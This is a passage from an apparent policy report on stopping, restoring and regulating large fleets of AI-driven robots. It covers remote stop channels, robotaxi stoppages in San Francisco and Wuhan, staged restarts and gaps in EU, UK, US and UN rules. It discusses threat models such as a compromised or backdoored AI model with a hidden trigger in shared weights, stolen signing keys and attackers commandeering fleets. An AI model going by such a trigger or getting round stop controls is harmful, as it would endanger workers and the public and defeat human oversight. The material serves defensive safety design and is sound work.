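With a remote fleet stop, one person at the maker can send a stop command to all 5,000 robots.

| Method | Robots stopped | Time once somebody acts | Main weakness |
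|---|---|---|---|
| One person at each robot's button | 25 | 12.5 minutes | People have to approach moving robots |
| Site-wide cut-off | 25 | Under two seconds | Somebody has to alert each warehouse |
| Remote fleet stop | 5,000 | Seconds, for robots that receive it | An attacker can block or misuse it |

The site-wide cut-off is the most dependable of the three within one building. But if the maker has ten people phoning 200 warehouses and each call takes two minutes, the last warehouse hears the warning after 40 minutes. In a fleet with only local stops, many robots would therefore still be moving long after the maker had recognised the attack.

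### A stop command in the wrong hands

The remote stop removes the delay, but it is a shared element, so whoever gains control of it can halt work in 200 warehouses at once. A false stop could also injure people if the fleet consists of walking robots that fall when they lose power, or cars in moving traffic.

Three design choices reduce this danger. The first is to limit the stop channel to stopping robots. Its messages should only be able to start a stopping procedure stored in the robot's protected software. They should not be able to restart a robot or carry routes, settings or new programs. A thief who gained control of the channel could then stop the fleet but could not use the channel to steer it. For this to work against a compromised AI model, the message also has to reach the safety-rated controller without passing through the main computer.

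Local override is the second choice. Staff who have checked that a stop was false should be able to cancel it with a key switch in the warehouse. The switch should cancel only the remote stop and leave the robots' emergency stop buttons working. Managers under pressure could well use the switch during a genuine attack, so two people should have to agree to use it, and the robots should first run slowly in an area without people.

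Third, the stop command needs its own keys, which authorize nothing else. If each of the 20 authorities has a different stop key, someone who steals one can halt only 250 robots. Anyone who has to stop the whole fleet in an emergency would need access to all 20 keys, preferably on separate devices that they keep offline until needed.

Stopping a fleet should be easier than restarting it. If any one of three people may order a stop, and each answers within a minute 90% of the time, at least one is available 99.9% of the time. Requiring two of the three, as for signing updates, lowers that to 97%. But if each person's credentials have a 1% chance of being stolen each year, the single-person rule carries about a 3% yearly chance of a theft that allows a false stop. That risk is probably worth accepting for wheeled robots in a warehouse. For driverless cars, the maker might require two people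 to order a stop on the road but only one to order the cars to pull over.

A fleet could also be designed to stop whenever it loses contact with the maker's cloud service. An attacker could then no longer keep the robots moving by blocking the stop command, but any cloud failure would halt every warehouse. The signal that permits robots to move should therefore come from a transmitter in the building rather than a central server.

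### RAND's safe-shutdown proposals

Vermeer and colleagues propose mandatory wireless receivers and safe-shutdown modes for mobile robots. A malfunctioning robot's first priority would be to avoid people, its second to avoid critical infrastructure, and its third to move to a safe area and await repair. This order matters for a drone, which can't simply stop in the air and may have to crash where nobody is underneath.

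The proposal is sensible for a robot whose navigation still works. If the AI model has been compromised, the last step becomes dangerous, because the attacker may control the program that would drive the robot to the safe area. A small, separate program in protected memory could drive the robot instead, but it would need its own way of detecting people. In the example warehouses, it would be safer for a compromised robot to brake where it is. Staff then need a mechanical brake release to push robots away from fire exits.

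RAND's examples also include an encrypted channel through which authorised people could steer a robot away from danger, and transmitters that tell robots to keep away from a place. Both could be useful during a fire, but a thief could do more harm with a channel that steers robots than with one that only stops them, and could use a stolen keep-away transmitter to drive robots towards people or out of a building. The maker should limit how many robots each channel can reach and keep both separate from the stop channel. Vermeer and colleagues also suggest a beacon that announces each robot's position and status, which would help staff find robots that haven't stopped. The safety-rated controller should provide the status, because a compromised main computer could send false reports.

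### When robotaxis stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan

Two large robotaxi stoppages show what can happen when many robots stop in public places. Neither is known to have involved an attacker.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but at about 5 pm so many were asking for confirmation that the staff fell behind, and some cars waited at the junctions. In its filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some of these stops had other causes, such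 as ordinary congestion. Over 96% of the 1,593 stops ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car.

San Francisco's emergency services described the effects in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters on their way to the burning substation had to move another stalled Waymo, and a third blocked a fire engine responding to a different fire. One public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold.

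Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm, but stopping new trips did not clear the streets, and the city received the most reports of problems between 6 and 8 pm. Stanford CIS noted that some cars had blocked each other. Staff might have had to free them in a certain order, which is difficult if the remote-support system treats each car separately.

The Wuhan stoppage on 31 March 2026 affected Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some stopped on elevated roads. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose 20-minute journey took nearly two hours and who stayed in the car because of the traffic rushing past. Police reported no injuries, though videos showed other vehicles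 hitting stopped cars.

| | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 829 drove in the affected area; nobody has published how many stalled | About 80 to more than 100 stopped |
| Duration | Stops of two minutes or more; service resumed the next day in most areas | Passengers stuck for up to two hours; no service for about four months |
| Emergency services | One ambulance delayed and two fire responses affected | Police had to help passengers |

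The Chinese news site ifeng, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost cloud connection that triggered a rule to stop in place. A professor whom Wang interviewed also thought a communication failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software. Baidu had not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily (2026), so this explanation remains unconfirmed. If it is correct, a hundred cars obstructed traffic because they followed their safety rule. The ifeng report adds that a draft national standard, completed in June 2026, would require cars to handle a poor connection safely without relying on remote staff.

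The evidence from San Francisco is limited because the city did not design its records to measure the effects of robotaxis, and the emergency number was receiving about 40% more calls than usual, mostly unrelated to robotaxis. Waymo argued in its filing that the event raised no safety issue that needed a new rule. It had already set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to tell cars that a region has lost power. These changes should prevent a repeat of that backlog, but they might not help in an earthquake that also cut the phone network.

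Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that the San Francisco stoppage was an "operational management failure" because the company couldn't help so many cars at once. The same could happen to the example fleet. If all 3,400 robots running at an average moment asked for help, and 20 remote staff needed three minutes for each, the last robot would wait eight and a half hours. A maker should therefore have to show that its robots can reach a safe state without remote help, and that its emergency line still works when every site calls at once. At the five minutes per call that San Francisco's dispatchers averaged, ten lines would need 100 minutes to handle calls from 200 warehouses.

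Stopped robots can also create new work if nobody collects them. In July 2026, Waymos stuck in holiday traffic in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked streets for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). A fleet stop needs a plan for clearing the robots before their batteries run down, starting with those in front of exits and on ambulance routes.

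### Reinstalling trusted software

Once the robots have stopped, the maker should replace the stolen keys, find out how the attacker got in and decide which earlier version to trust before sending a corrected update through the usual channel. If the attacker still controls that channel, sending an update through it would repeat the compromise. Investigators also need a few untouched robots, because reinstalling the software erases evidence.

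Each warehouse should then reinstall its robots' software from a copy that was offline during the attack. A technician connects the copy by cable, and a small program in read-only memory checks the signatures, erases the main computer's storage and installs the software. The robot should not rely on the old software to confirm the installation, since a hostile program could display a success message and stay in place. A separate chip that hashes the installed files gives better evidence. In the shared design, the safety-rated controller also needs new software, and someone has to test the scanner with a dummy before people go near the robot.

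Suppose reinstallation takes 30 minutes and can be done on five robots at a time. If local staff know the procedure, they can restore a warehouse's 25 robots in two and a half hours. If the maker instead sends ten technicians, who each finish one warehouse a day, restoring all 200 warehouses takes 20 working days. Training two people at every site is probably the cheapest way to shorten the recovery, although each offline copy also needs protection from theft and tampering.

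### Restarting in groups

The maker can't be sure that the reinstallation removed everything, so the robots should not all restart together. Starting with two warehouses keeps to the limit of 50 robots. If each day's group is twice as large as the last, 126 warehouses are running after six days, and the remaining 74 can follow on the seventh. In each warehouse, the robots should begin at reduced speed in aisles without people.

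A hidden trigger could still stay inactive until the whole fleet is back in operation. If the maker doesn't know what caused the compromise, it should restart only robots whose surviving safeguards would keep the harm within the limit, or else keep people out of the aisles where the robots run.

Apollo Go's return to Wuhan is a partial example. According to FintecDaily, its cars reappeared in some suburban districts in August 2026, away from the busiest streets. Starting on easier roads is reasonable, but Baidu has not published its corrections, so outsiders can't judge whether the next group of cars would stop again after losing the cloud connection. The stoppage also delayed Baidu's competitors. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that China suspended new robotaxi permits nationwide afterward, and *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation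 des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) describes their return in July.

### Doing essential work by hand

A company will find it easier to keep unsafe robots switched off if people can do the most urgent work. Suppose each warehouse in the example fleet ships 6,000 boxes a day, and 5% of them contain medicines or other essential goods. If one person with a trolley can fetch 20 boxes an hour, fetching those 300 boxes takes 15 hours of work, which two people can do in a day.

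The people also need to know where the boxes are. If only the cloud service has a record of which shelf holds which medicine, two trained workers could spend the day searching. Each warehouse should keep a recent list of box locations, stored locally or printed, and label its shelves so that people can read them. The shelves must also be within human reach, which a company may forget when it designs a building for robots.

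Vermeer and colleagues warn that trained people could be in short supply after a large attack if robots have taken over much of the repair and restoration of services. Warehouses can probably find temporary workers to carry boxes, but hospitals and power companies would have more difficulty because their work takes longer to learn and skills fade without practice.

### A drill with pass criteria

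A written plan doesn't show that people can carry it out. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Koopman called for mock disaster drills with city officials after the San Francisco stoppage. SFMTA asked regulators to require robotaxi companies to have emergency plans and test them with public agencies, with requirements that increase with fleet size. Texas is introducing a requirement for emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

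A drill for the example fleet could start with the main network unavailable and a test program that makes each robot's main computer ignore stop commands. The times below are starting points that a maker and its customers could adjust.

| Task | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Recognise the problem | Somebody orders a stop within 10 minutes of the first abnormal movement |
| Stop the robots | At least 95% are in a safe state one minute after the order, and all of them after 15 minutes |
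| Clear the exits | Staff have moved every robot away from emergency exits within 5 minutes of the last stop |
| Handle a false stop | One stolen stop key halts no more than 250 robots, and their warehouses resume work within an hour |
| Reinstall | All 25 robots in a warehouse have trusted software within 4 hours, without the maker's servers |
| Work by hand | Staff ship the 300 essential boxes that day |

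Response time is measured from the first abnormal movement because much of the delay may come before anyone gives an order. In San Francisco, 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service.

The 95% criterion needs the second deadline because 95% of the fleet is 4,750 robots, and the 250 that keep moving could still strike 25 people. In a single warehouse, at least 24 of the 25 robots have to stop within a minute, which leaves at most one for the staff to stop by hand. The robot that fails to stop should not be the same one in every drill.

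One successful drill is weak evidence that the robots will stop reliably. If all 25 robots stop and their results are independent, the maker can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 11%. If all 75 robots across three warehouses stop, the same calculation gives a limit just below 4%. The warehouses should differ in layout and radio conditions, because robots that share software may all fail under the same conditions.

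Drills take little time away from normal work. Two half-hour stops a year in every warehouse would take up 5,000 robot-hours, or about 0.02% of the fleet's running time. Reinstallation takes longer, so each warehouse could practise it on a few robots and test all 25 less often.

The drill can also be dangerous, because an attacker would want to install a program that ignores stop commands. Staff should load the program by cable, with people out of the aisles and the hard-wired stop buttons working. Afterwards they should remove it by reinstalling each robot's software from the offline copy. If the test program is still there when a robot restarts, the warehouse has failed the reinstallation part of the drill.

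## Deciding who is responsible: what laws and standards already require

Somebody has to organise such a drill, pay for it and fix whatever fails. The robot maker is the obvious choice to meet most fleet-level requirements, because it holds the signing keys and knows how many robots it has sold. But the maker doesn't employ the people who press the stop buttons, and it may have bought the AI model from another company.

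### Dividing the work

Suppose the maker of the example fleet buys its AI model from a supplier, and a company called an integrator installs the robots in each warehouse and adapts them to the building. Five parties could then divide the requirements as follows.

| Party | What it should do | Robots it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Assess the fleet, list the shared elements, separate the safety software, stage updates, limit the robots under one authority | 5,000 |
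| Model supplier | Protect the training data and weights, report every change, warn all makers that use the model | Every robot with the model, if makers report their numbers |
| Integrator | Install barriers and the site-wide cut-off, check that the warehouse can work without outside connections | 25 at a time |
| Site operator | Train staff, run drills, choose when to install updates, keep essential work going by hand | 25 |
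| Regulator | Decide how much harm one event may cause, inspect the maker, add up fleets that depend on the same element | Whatever companies have to report |

At present, all five could do their usual jobs well without anybody assessing the fleet. The maker has documents for one robot that meets PL d. The supplier has tested the model on standard tasks, the integrator has checked the aisles in one building, and the operator has trained its pickers. An inspector would find the robot's file complete, but nobody has had to work out what a false update to 5,000 robots would do.

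Even a careful maker may underestimate the risk from a shared model because it counts only its own robots. If the supplier sells the same model to four makers with 5,000 robots each, a hidden trigger in the weights reaches 20,000 robots. If one robot in ten has a person within reach, 2,000 people are at risk, but each maker would estimate only 500. Makers are unlikely to tell their competitors how many robots they have sold, so they would have to report the numbers in confidence to the supplier or a regulator.

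Responsibility is easier to divide when one company fills several roles. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a company that builds machinery for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. A company like Amazon, which develops robots and runs the warehouses they work in, already has most of the information it needs for a fleet assessment, but it has no outside customer who could insist on seeing the assessment.

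### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers the robots in the example fleet. It excludes cars, and therefore robotaxis. It also excludes many household appliances, so most robot vacuums come under other EU laws.

Annex III contains the health and safety requirements for machines, and two of its sections deal with compromise. Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, requires that connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The maker must identify safety-critical software and data and protect them adequately against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely, and it must collect evidence of any change to its software, legitimate or not.

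Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazardous situation, where the circumstances and risks call for it. Neither a software fault nor a lost connection in a wireless control may create a hazardous situation. The machine and its operators may not change settings in a way that could be hazardous, even while the machine is learning. A log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software must remain available for five years after each upload.

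A maker could probably show easily that the separate design from the earlier comparison, with its cable and key switch, meets these requirements. The shared design, in which the AI model and the safety software use the same server and signature, is harder to judge. Its maker could argue that the signature is adequate protection, since neither section requires a separate key or update channel. An inspector could reply that the theft of a signing key is reasonably foreseeable. But even if the inspector won and the maker separated the two update channels, the maker could still send a new AI model to all 5,000 robots in one night.

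The words "third parties" may not cover a maker's own employee or an AI model that misbehaves without an attacker, which leaves a gap similar to the one in the ISO 12100 draft. Section 1.2.1 does require machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to stay within their defined task and movement space, but a maker could argue that a model that no longer learns after release isn't self-evolving.

The regulation's definitions also leave the model supplier with few duties. Software counts as a safety component if a company sells it separately to carry out a safety function and its failure would endanger people. A company selling a program that stops robots when people are near would therefore have duties. The supplier of a model that only plans movements probably would not, although that model can affect every robot in the fleet.

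Updates cause a similar problem. Anyone other than the original maker who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the duties of a manufacturer. But a modification is substantial only if the maker did not foresee or plan it and it calls for certain new protective measures. A new AI model that the maker always intended to release is therefore not a substantial modification, even if it changes how every robot moves. The maker should have considered it in the original risk assessment, because foreseen digital changes count as part of the machine's lifetime, but nobody can predict much about how a model will behave before it exists.

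In one place, the regulation does require the European Commission to consider how many people a danger could affect. The Commission must do this when it judges the risk from a category of machinery that it could add to Annex I, a list of machinery that needs stricter checks. It can put a category with a serious risk in the strictest part of the list if existing assessment methods are uncertain for a new technology.

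Mobile robots that take AI updates from a common source would be a plausible candidate for listing. An independent body would then have to examine them before sale, and the EU would not need a new law to require this. But that body would judge the robots by Annex III, which does not limit how many robots one update may reach.

A European standard, EN 50742, is meant to turn section 1.1.9 into engineering requirements. CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical equipment, released a draft for comment in 2025. The draft let makers choose between the standard's own method and the IEC 62443 series. Makers who follow the final version will gain a legal presumption of conformity only after the EU lists it in its Official Journal. EN 50742 should make individual robots harder to tamper with, but it isn't designed to limit a fleet either.

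### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most products that connect to a network or another device. It also covers the maker's cloud services if the product needs them for one of its functions, so a robot's update server and remote-support service may count as part of the robot. The Act has been in force since December 2024, but most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027.

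The closest thing to a fleet-level requirement in EU law is probably in Annex I of the Act, which requires a product to minimise its negative effects on the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. This would apply to a compromised robot that floods the warehouse network with messages. But availability only means that a service keeps running, so the requirement may not cover a robot that takes over another robot and makes it swing its arm at a picker.

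The Act also requires makers to reduce the impact of security incidents and to consider users' health and safety when they assess cybersecurity risks. A regulator could argue that these duties together oblige a maker to limit how many robots an attacker can reach with one stolen key. A maker could respond that the duties apply to each robot separately. Official guidance could settle the question without changing the law.

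Guidance would also help with staged rollouts, because the Act requires makers to distribute available security updates without delay. A maker that takes four days to send a security fix to the whole fleet might have to justify the wait. Even a maker with good reasons to stage the rollout might release faster to avoid a legal dispute.

The Act's reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns of an actively exploited flaw, or of a severe incident affecting the security of its product, must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and more details within 72. The Act's introductory text cites malicious code in a maker's update channel as an example of a severe incident, so a false update to the example fleet would qualify. The warning could come too late for that fleet, whose robots might all install the update within eight hours. It would be more useful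 to other makers that use the same model or software library.

These duties would probably not have applied to the flaws at DJI, Shark and Yarbo, even if the duties had taken effect earlier. A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it without the owner's permission, and researchers found these flaws before any known attack. A fleet-level rule should require makers to report a flaw as soon as they learn that it lets one customer's login command other people's robots.

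### Industrial robots, cars and China's humanoids

ISO published new editions of both parts of its industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, in 2025. Part 1 is for the robot maker and Part 2 is for the integrator. Both now cover cybersecurity where it affects the robot's safety. This division makes it clear who has to do what, but Part 1 covers only the robot and Part 2 only the installation, so neither covers the maker's update server.

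The rules for cars go further. UN Regulation 155, the companion to the regulation on vehicle software updates, requires a car maker to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity. The maker must consider a list of threats, including attacks through its servers, tampering with over-the-air updates and theft of a software provider's keys. It must also manage risks from suppliers, monitor vehicles on the road and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

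UN Regulation 155 would be a better model for robot fleets than any of the machinery rules, because its assessment includes the servers that can command every car of a type. An equivalent for robots would require the example fleet's maker to examine its update server and support logins, and an authority to check that work. But Regulation 155 doesn't limit how many vehicles one server may command, and the United States, where Waymo has most of its cars, doesn't apply UN vehicle regulations.

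In early 2026, a technical committee under China's industry ministry published a standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI, with safety and ethics as one of its six parts. The system is mainly a plan for which standards to write and how they should fit together. Its effect on fleets will depend on whether the detailed safety standards treat a shared cloud model as part of the robot.

### The US restriction on foreign-made robots

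The United States restricts mobile robots by origin. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises most electronic devices before they go on sale, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of security risks. New models of listed devices cannot get authorisation. In its notice, the FCC (2026) cites the danger that somebody could "remotely commandeer the robots", which is also a concern in a fleet assessment.

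K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) sets out the definition of a covered robot. The robot can move around, works at a distance from its operator, and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station. It also has a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as navigation or remote command. AI model weights count as software. The definition includes many robot vacuums and lawn mowers but excludes connected vehicles, aircraft, medical devices and fixed industrial arms.

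The government based its decision partly on real flaws, including the remote access to thousands of home robots in early 2026 and the Unitree flaw that could spread from robot to robot. But the test it chose doesn't measure how many robots one compromise can reach. An American maker could sell 5,000 robots that all trust one signing key, while a foreign maker would need an exemption even if it divided its fleet into 100 authorities and kept the safety software separate.

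According to K&L Gates, a robot is exempt from the restriction if American components make up more than 65% of its value, a threshold that rises to 70% in 2029. A $10,000 robot with $7,000 of American parts would qualify today, regardless of who held its signing keys. The Department of War can also exempt a particular foreign robot or class of robots, but K&L Gates expects these decisions to depend more on commitments to manufacture in the United States than on a technical security audit. This looks like a missed opportunity, since the department could have required separate keys and staged updates.

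Foreign robot models that the FCC had already authorised can stay on sale, so fleets of them can still grow. An FCC notice quoted in Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* also allows them to keep receiving software updates until at least 1 January 2029. This exception is sensible because robots without updates would keep their known flaws, but it also leaves open the channel through which a foreign maker, or someone who had broken into its servers, could take over the robots.

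One serious argument for considering origin is that a government could order a maker to misuse its signing key, and the robots would accept the update as genuine. Robert Little, a business adviser and former head of robotics strategy at Novanta, gave a version of this argument in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026). Little thinks the US government restricted more than individual companies because the Chinese government has authority over firms that operate in China. A second signature from an independent organisation in the buyer's country would reduce the risk of such misuse.

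Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, told Demaitre that the restriction could slow American work on AI for robots by cutting researchers off from future low-cost Chinese robots before comparable Western ones exist. Rueben Scriven of the market research firm Interact Analysis expects it to hold back the American humanoid industry more than its Chinese competitors, most of which have not entered the US market. Evan Beard, head of the American robot maker Standard Bots, strongly supports it, but his company stands to gain from weaker foreign competition.

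Congress may add another restriction based on a robot's origin. The defence bill that the House of Representatives passed in July would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoid robots made by foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). Neither measure would require an American manufacturer to divide its fleet or protect its update channel.

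### Britain's rule for companies that control electricity use

Britain plans to regulate some companies according to how much electrical power they can control remotely. These companies, called load controllers, adjust when electric cars charge, heat pumps run or batteries release power. An attacker who took over a load controller with 300 megawatts (MW) under its control might destabilise a grid already in difficulty. Clause 6 of the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would make load controllers of that size operators of an essential service, with legal duties to protect their systems and report serious incidents.

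The bill is not yet law. The House of Lords is due to consider it again on 7 December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). In June, Britain's energy department, DESNZ, expected the bill to become law in spring 2027 and the rules to take effect around that autumn. Companies would have until the end of 2029 to meet all the security expectations.

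DESNZ's consultation paper *Large Load Controllers* (2026) proposes that a company add up the maximum rated power of all the relevant appliances it can control in Great Britain, whether in homes, shops or factories, even if it never runs them at full power. For example, 6,000 public chargers of 50 kilowatts would reach the threshold, as would about 43,000 home chargers of 7 kilowatts. An intermediary that can change or time the commands would have to make its own count. According to the UK government's factsheet on the bill, *Large load controllers*, a company must notify the regulator within three months of reaching the threshold.

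Most of this would suit robots well. Rated power, unlike normal use, indicates what an attacker could do with the appliances. The count is also based on actual control rather than ownership, so a maker that can command 5,000 robots belonging to 200 customers couldn't avoid the threshold by pointing out that no customer owns more than 25.

The rule would also affect few companies, 11 in the first year by the government's central estimate. By DESNZ's figures, they would together spend an extra £2.0 million to £2.3 million a year on cybersecurity, or about £200,000 each. For the maker of the example fleet, the same expense would be £40 per robot a year. Dividing the fleet into 20 authorities would cost more, but these figures suggest that basic security duties need not be prohibitively expensive.

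DESNZ does not intend to regulate manufacturers that only send firmware updates to appliances. Copying this exclusion into a robot rule would be a serious mistake. Each of the 200 warehouses would fall below the threshold because it commands only 25 robots, and the maker might be exempt because it only sends updates. The rule would then not cover the most dangerous shared element in the fleet. A robot rule should count every robot that an organisation can command, update or retrain.

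The threshold also determines only which companies have to meet the security duties. A load controller with 600 MW doesn't have to divide its systems in two, so the British plan has no equivalent of a cap on robots under one authority. The duties describe outcomes instead of prescribing technical measures, partly because DESNZ fears that detailed rules would hold back a new industry. That is reasonable for choosing an encryption method or organising a security team. But if the rules don't state a numerical limit, such as 50 robots per event, each maker will choose its own.

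### What a robot threshold should count

A charger can be rated by its power, but no single number measures how dangerous a robot is. The number of robots in a fleet is easy to check, but ranking fleets by it would put 68,000 talking desk robots far above 5,000 driverless cars. Mass and speed can be combined into kinetic energy, and the rough results are below.

| Robot | Mass and top speed | Energy of one | Energy of 5,000 |
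|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner | 4 kg, 0.3 m/s | 0.2 joules | 900 joules |
| Humanoid | 66 kg, 1.5 m/s | 74 joules | 370 kilojoules |
| Warehouse robot with a load | 150 kg, 2 m/s | 300 joules | 1.5 megajoules |
| Driverless car | 2,000 kg, 30 m/s | 900 kilojoules | 4.5 gigajoules |

Energy is a poor threshold, even though it separates the vacuum cleaner from the car. Two cars have more energy than the whole warehouse fleet, so a limit low enough to include that fleet would also include anyone with two driverless cars. An energy threshold also does not account for what a robot can do with its hands, since a humanoid could turn on a gas stove while barely moving.

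Access to people is the most relevant measure, since a robot in an empty building can't hit anyone. But the number of people nearby changes by the hour, and a company could underestimate it. A regulator could follow the British approach and count the people who might be within reach at the busiest time.

Combining these measures is probably the most practical solution. The regulator would first exclude robots that could not seriously injure anyone even if an attacker removed every software limit. It would then count the remaining robots that one organisation can command, with a lower threshold for homes and public places. Makers already have to know their robots' mass, speed and intended surroundings, so they would need little new information.

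The threshold could be based on the capacity of emergency services, much as the British threshold is based on what the grid can withstand in a vulnerable state. Suppose a region's hospitals can treat 100 seriously injured people at once on a busy day. If one robot in ten has a person within reach, the region's threshold would be 1,000 robots.

It makes sense to set the threshold by region as well as nationally. Energy UK (2024), an association of energy companies, accepted that 300 MW could cause blackouts nationally but warned that much less could affect a local network. Likewise, 1,000 robots in one city could injure enough people to overwhelm its hospitals, while the same number of robots spread across a country might injure few people in any one place. The regulator would also have to count fleets from different makers together if they use the same model.

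### RAND's position and the case against new rules

Vermeer and colleagues also ask how much regulation robots need. Their worst scenario is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. In it, robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks. Other vehicles block the highways and keep emergency services away, and driverless locomotives block the railway. They say the attack would endanger about a million people and disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity.

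This scenario is imaginary, and no known incident has come close to it. The attacker would need explosives as well as control over several kinds of machines from different makers. The scenario is useful for fleet assessment mainly because it shows how machines can make each other's effects worse. Cars that block a road may hurt nobody, but they are far more dangerous if drones have just started a fire at the other end. An assessor who examined each fleet separately would miss this, so a regulator should jointly assess fleets that work in the same area.

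RAND arranges the remedies in a pyramid. The base is design for safety from the beginning, including software that fails gradually and people who monitor hazardous operations. The middle layer is security rules to prevent tampering and hacking. The top is law and incentives, such as liability for makers, mandatory standards and, for the most dangerous uses, bans.

How strict these measures should be depends on the robot and the place. A robot vacuum cleaner would need few rules in an ordinary office and more on a military base, and it would not be allowed in a military command centre. Vermeer and colleagues also recommend giving a robot only the abilities it needs for its job. A robot that only carries boxes from one conveyor to another doesn't need hands, and leaving them out protects people even if the robot is compromised. Similarly, a robot could have a smaller on-board computer that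 cannot run a highly capable AI model, though a walking robot would still need enough computing power to keep its balance.

Vermeer and colleagues think that, for most robots, the benefits outweigh the risks and existing security practice could reduce those risks if makers applied it properly. The 2026 cases offer some support for this view. Checking which robot a customer may command is ordinary good practice, and it would have prevented the flaws at DJI and Shark. A government could achieve a lot by enforcing such basic measures before writing any rules about fleets.

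Even if existing practice were followed perfectly, it would not limit how many robots someone could command with a stolen signing key. Vermeer and colleagues see a possible "systemic vulnerability" in robots that combine high mobility, skilful hands and enough on-board computing for artificial general intelligence. They suggest that some sensitive places might have to ban such robots or regulate them closely.

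They also warn that most, if not all, restrictions on robots' abilities would have an economic cost. The abilities that make a robot useful also make it dangerous after a compromise. Bans are hard to enforce, and a maker might follow the wording of one while evading its purpose. These are strong arguments against limiting what robots can do, but they apply less to most fleet-level requirements, because a warehouse robot can do the same work whether it shares its signing key with 49 other robots or 4,999. Those requirements mainly mean extra staff, slower updates and more testing.

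Waymo argued more directly against new rules in its filing on the San Francisco stoppage. A maker usually understands its own system better than a regulator does, and a rule written after one incident may not suit the next. But a company can more easily correct a problem it has seen than prepare for one it hasn't, such as the theft of its signing keys. It also has little reason to count other makers' robots that run the same model.

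### Coverage of the fleet-level requirements

The table below rates four sets of rules. "Partly" means that a rule covers the subject in general terms or only for one machine. The Cyber Resilience Act column includes duties that begin in December 2027. ISO 10218 is voluntary, and UN Regulation 155 applies to road vehicles, not warehouse robots. The US restriction contains none of these requirements, and China's standard system is too general to rate.

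| Fleet-level requirement | EU Machinery Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act | ISO 10218:2025 | UN Regulation 155 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the shared elements and how many robots each can reach | Absent | Partly: software components, but no count of robots | Absent | Partly: servers and suppliers, but no count of vehicles |
| Estimate the harm if many robots are compromised together | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
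| Keep safety functions out of reach of an AI update | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Protect updates against tampering | Covered for safety software | Covered | Partly | Covered |
| Release updates in stages | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Limit the robots under one authority | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Stop the robots even if the AI model is compromised | Partly: one machine at a time | Absent | Partly: one robot or installation | Absent |
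| Restore trusted software and practise doing so | Absent | Partly: recovery, but no drills | Absent | Partly: response to attacks, but no fleet drills |
| Report a compromise of the fleet | Partly: if the machine presents a risk | Covered | Absent | Partly: at least once a year |
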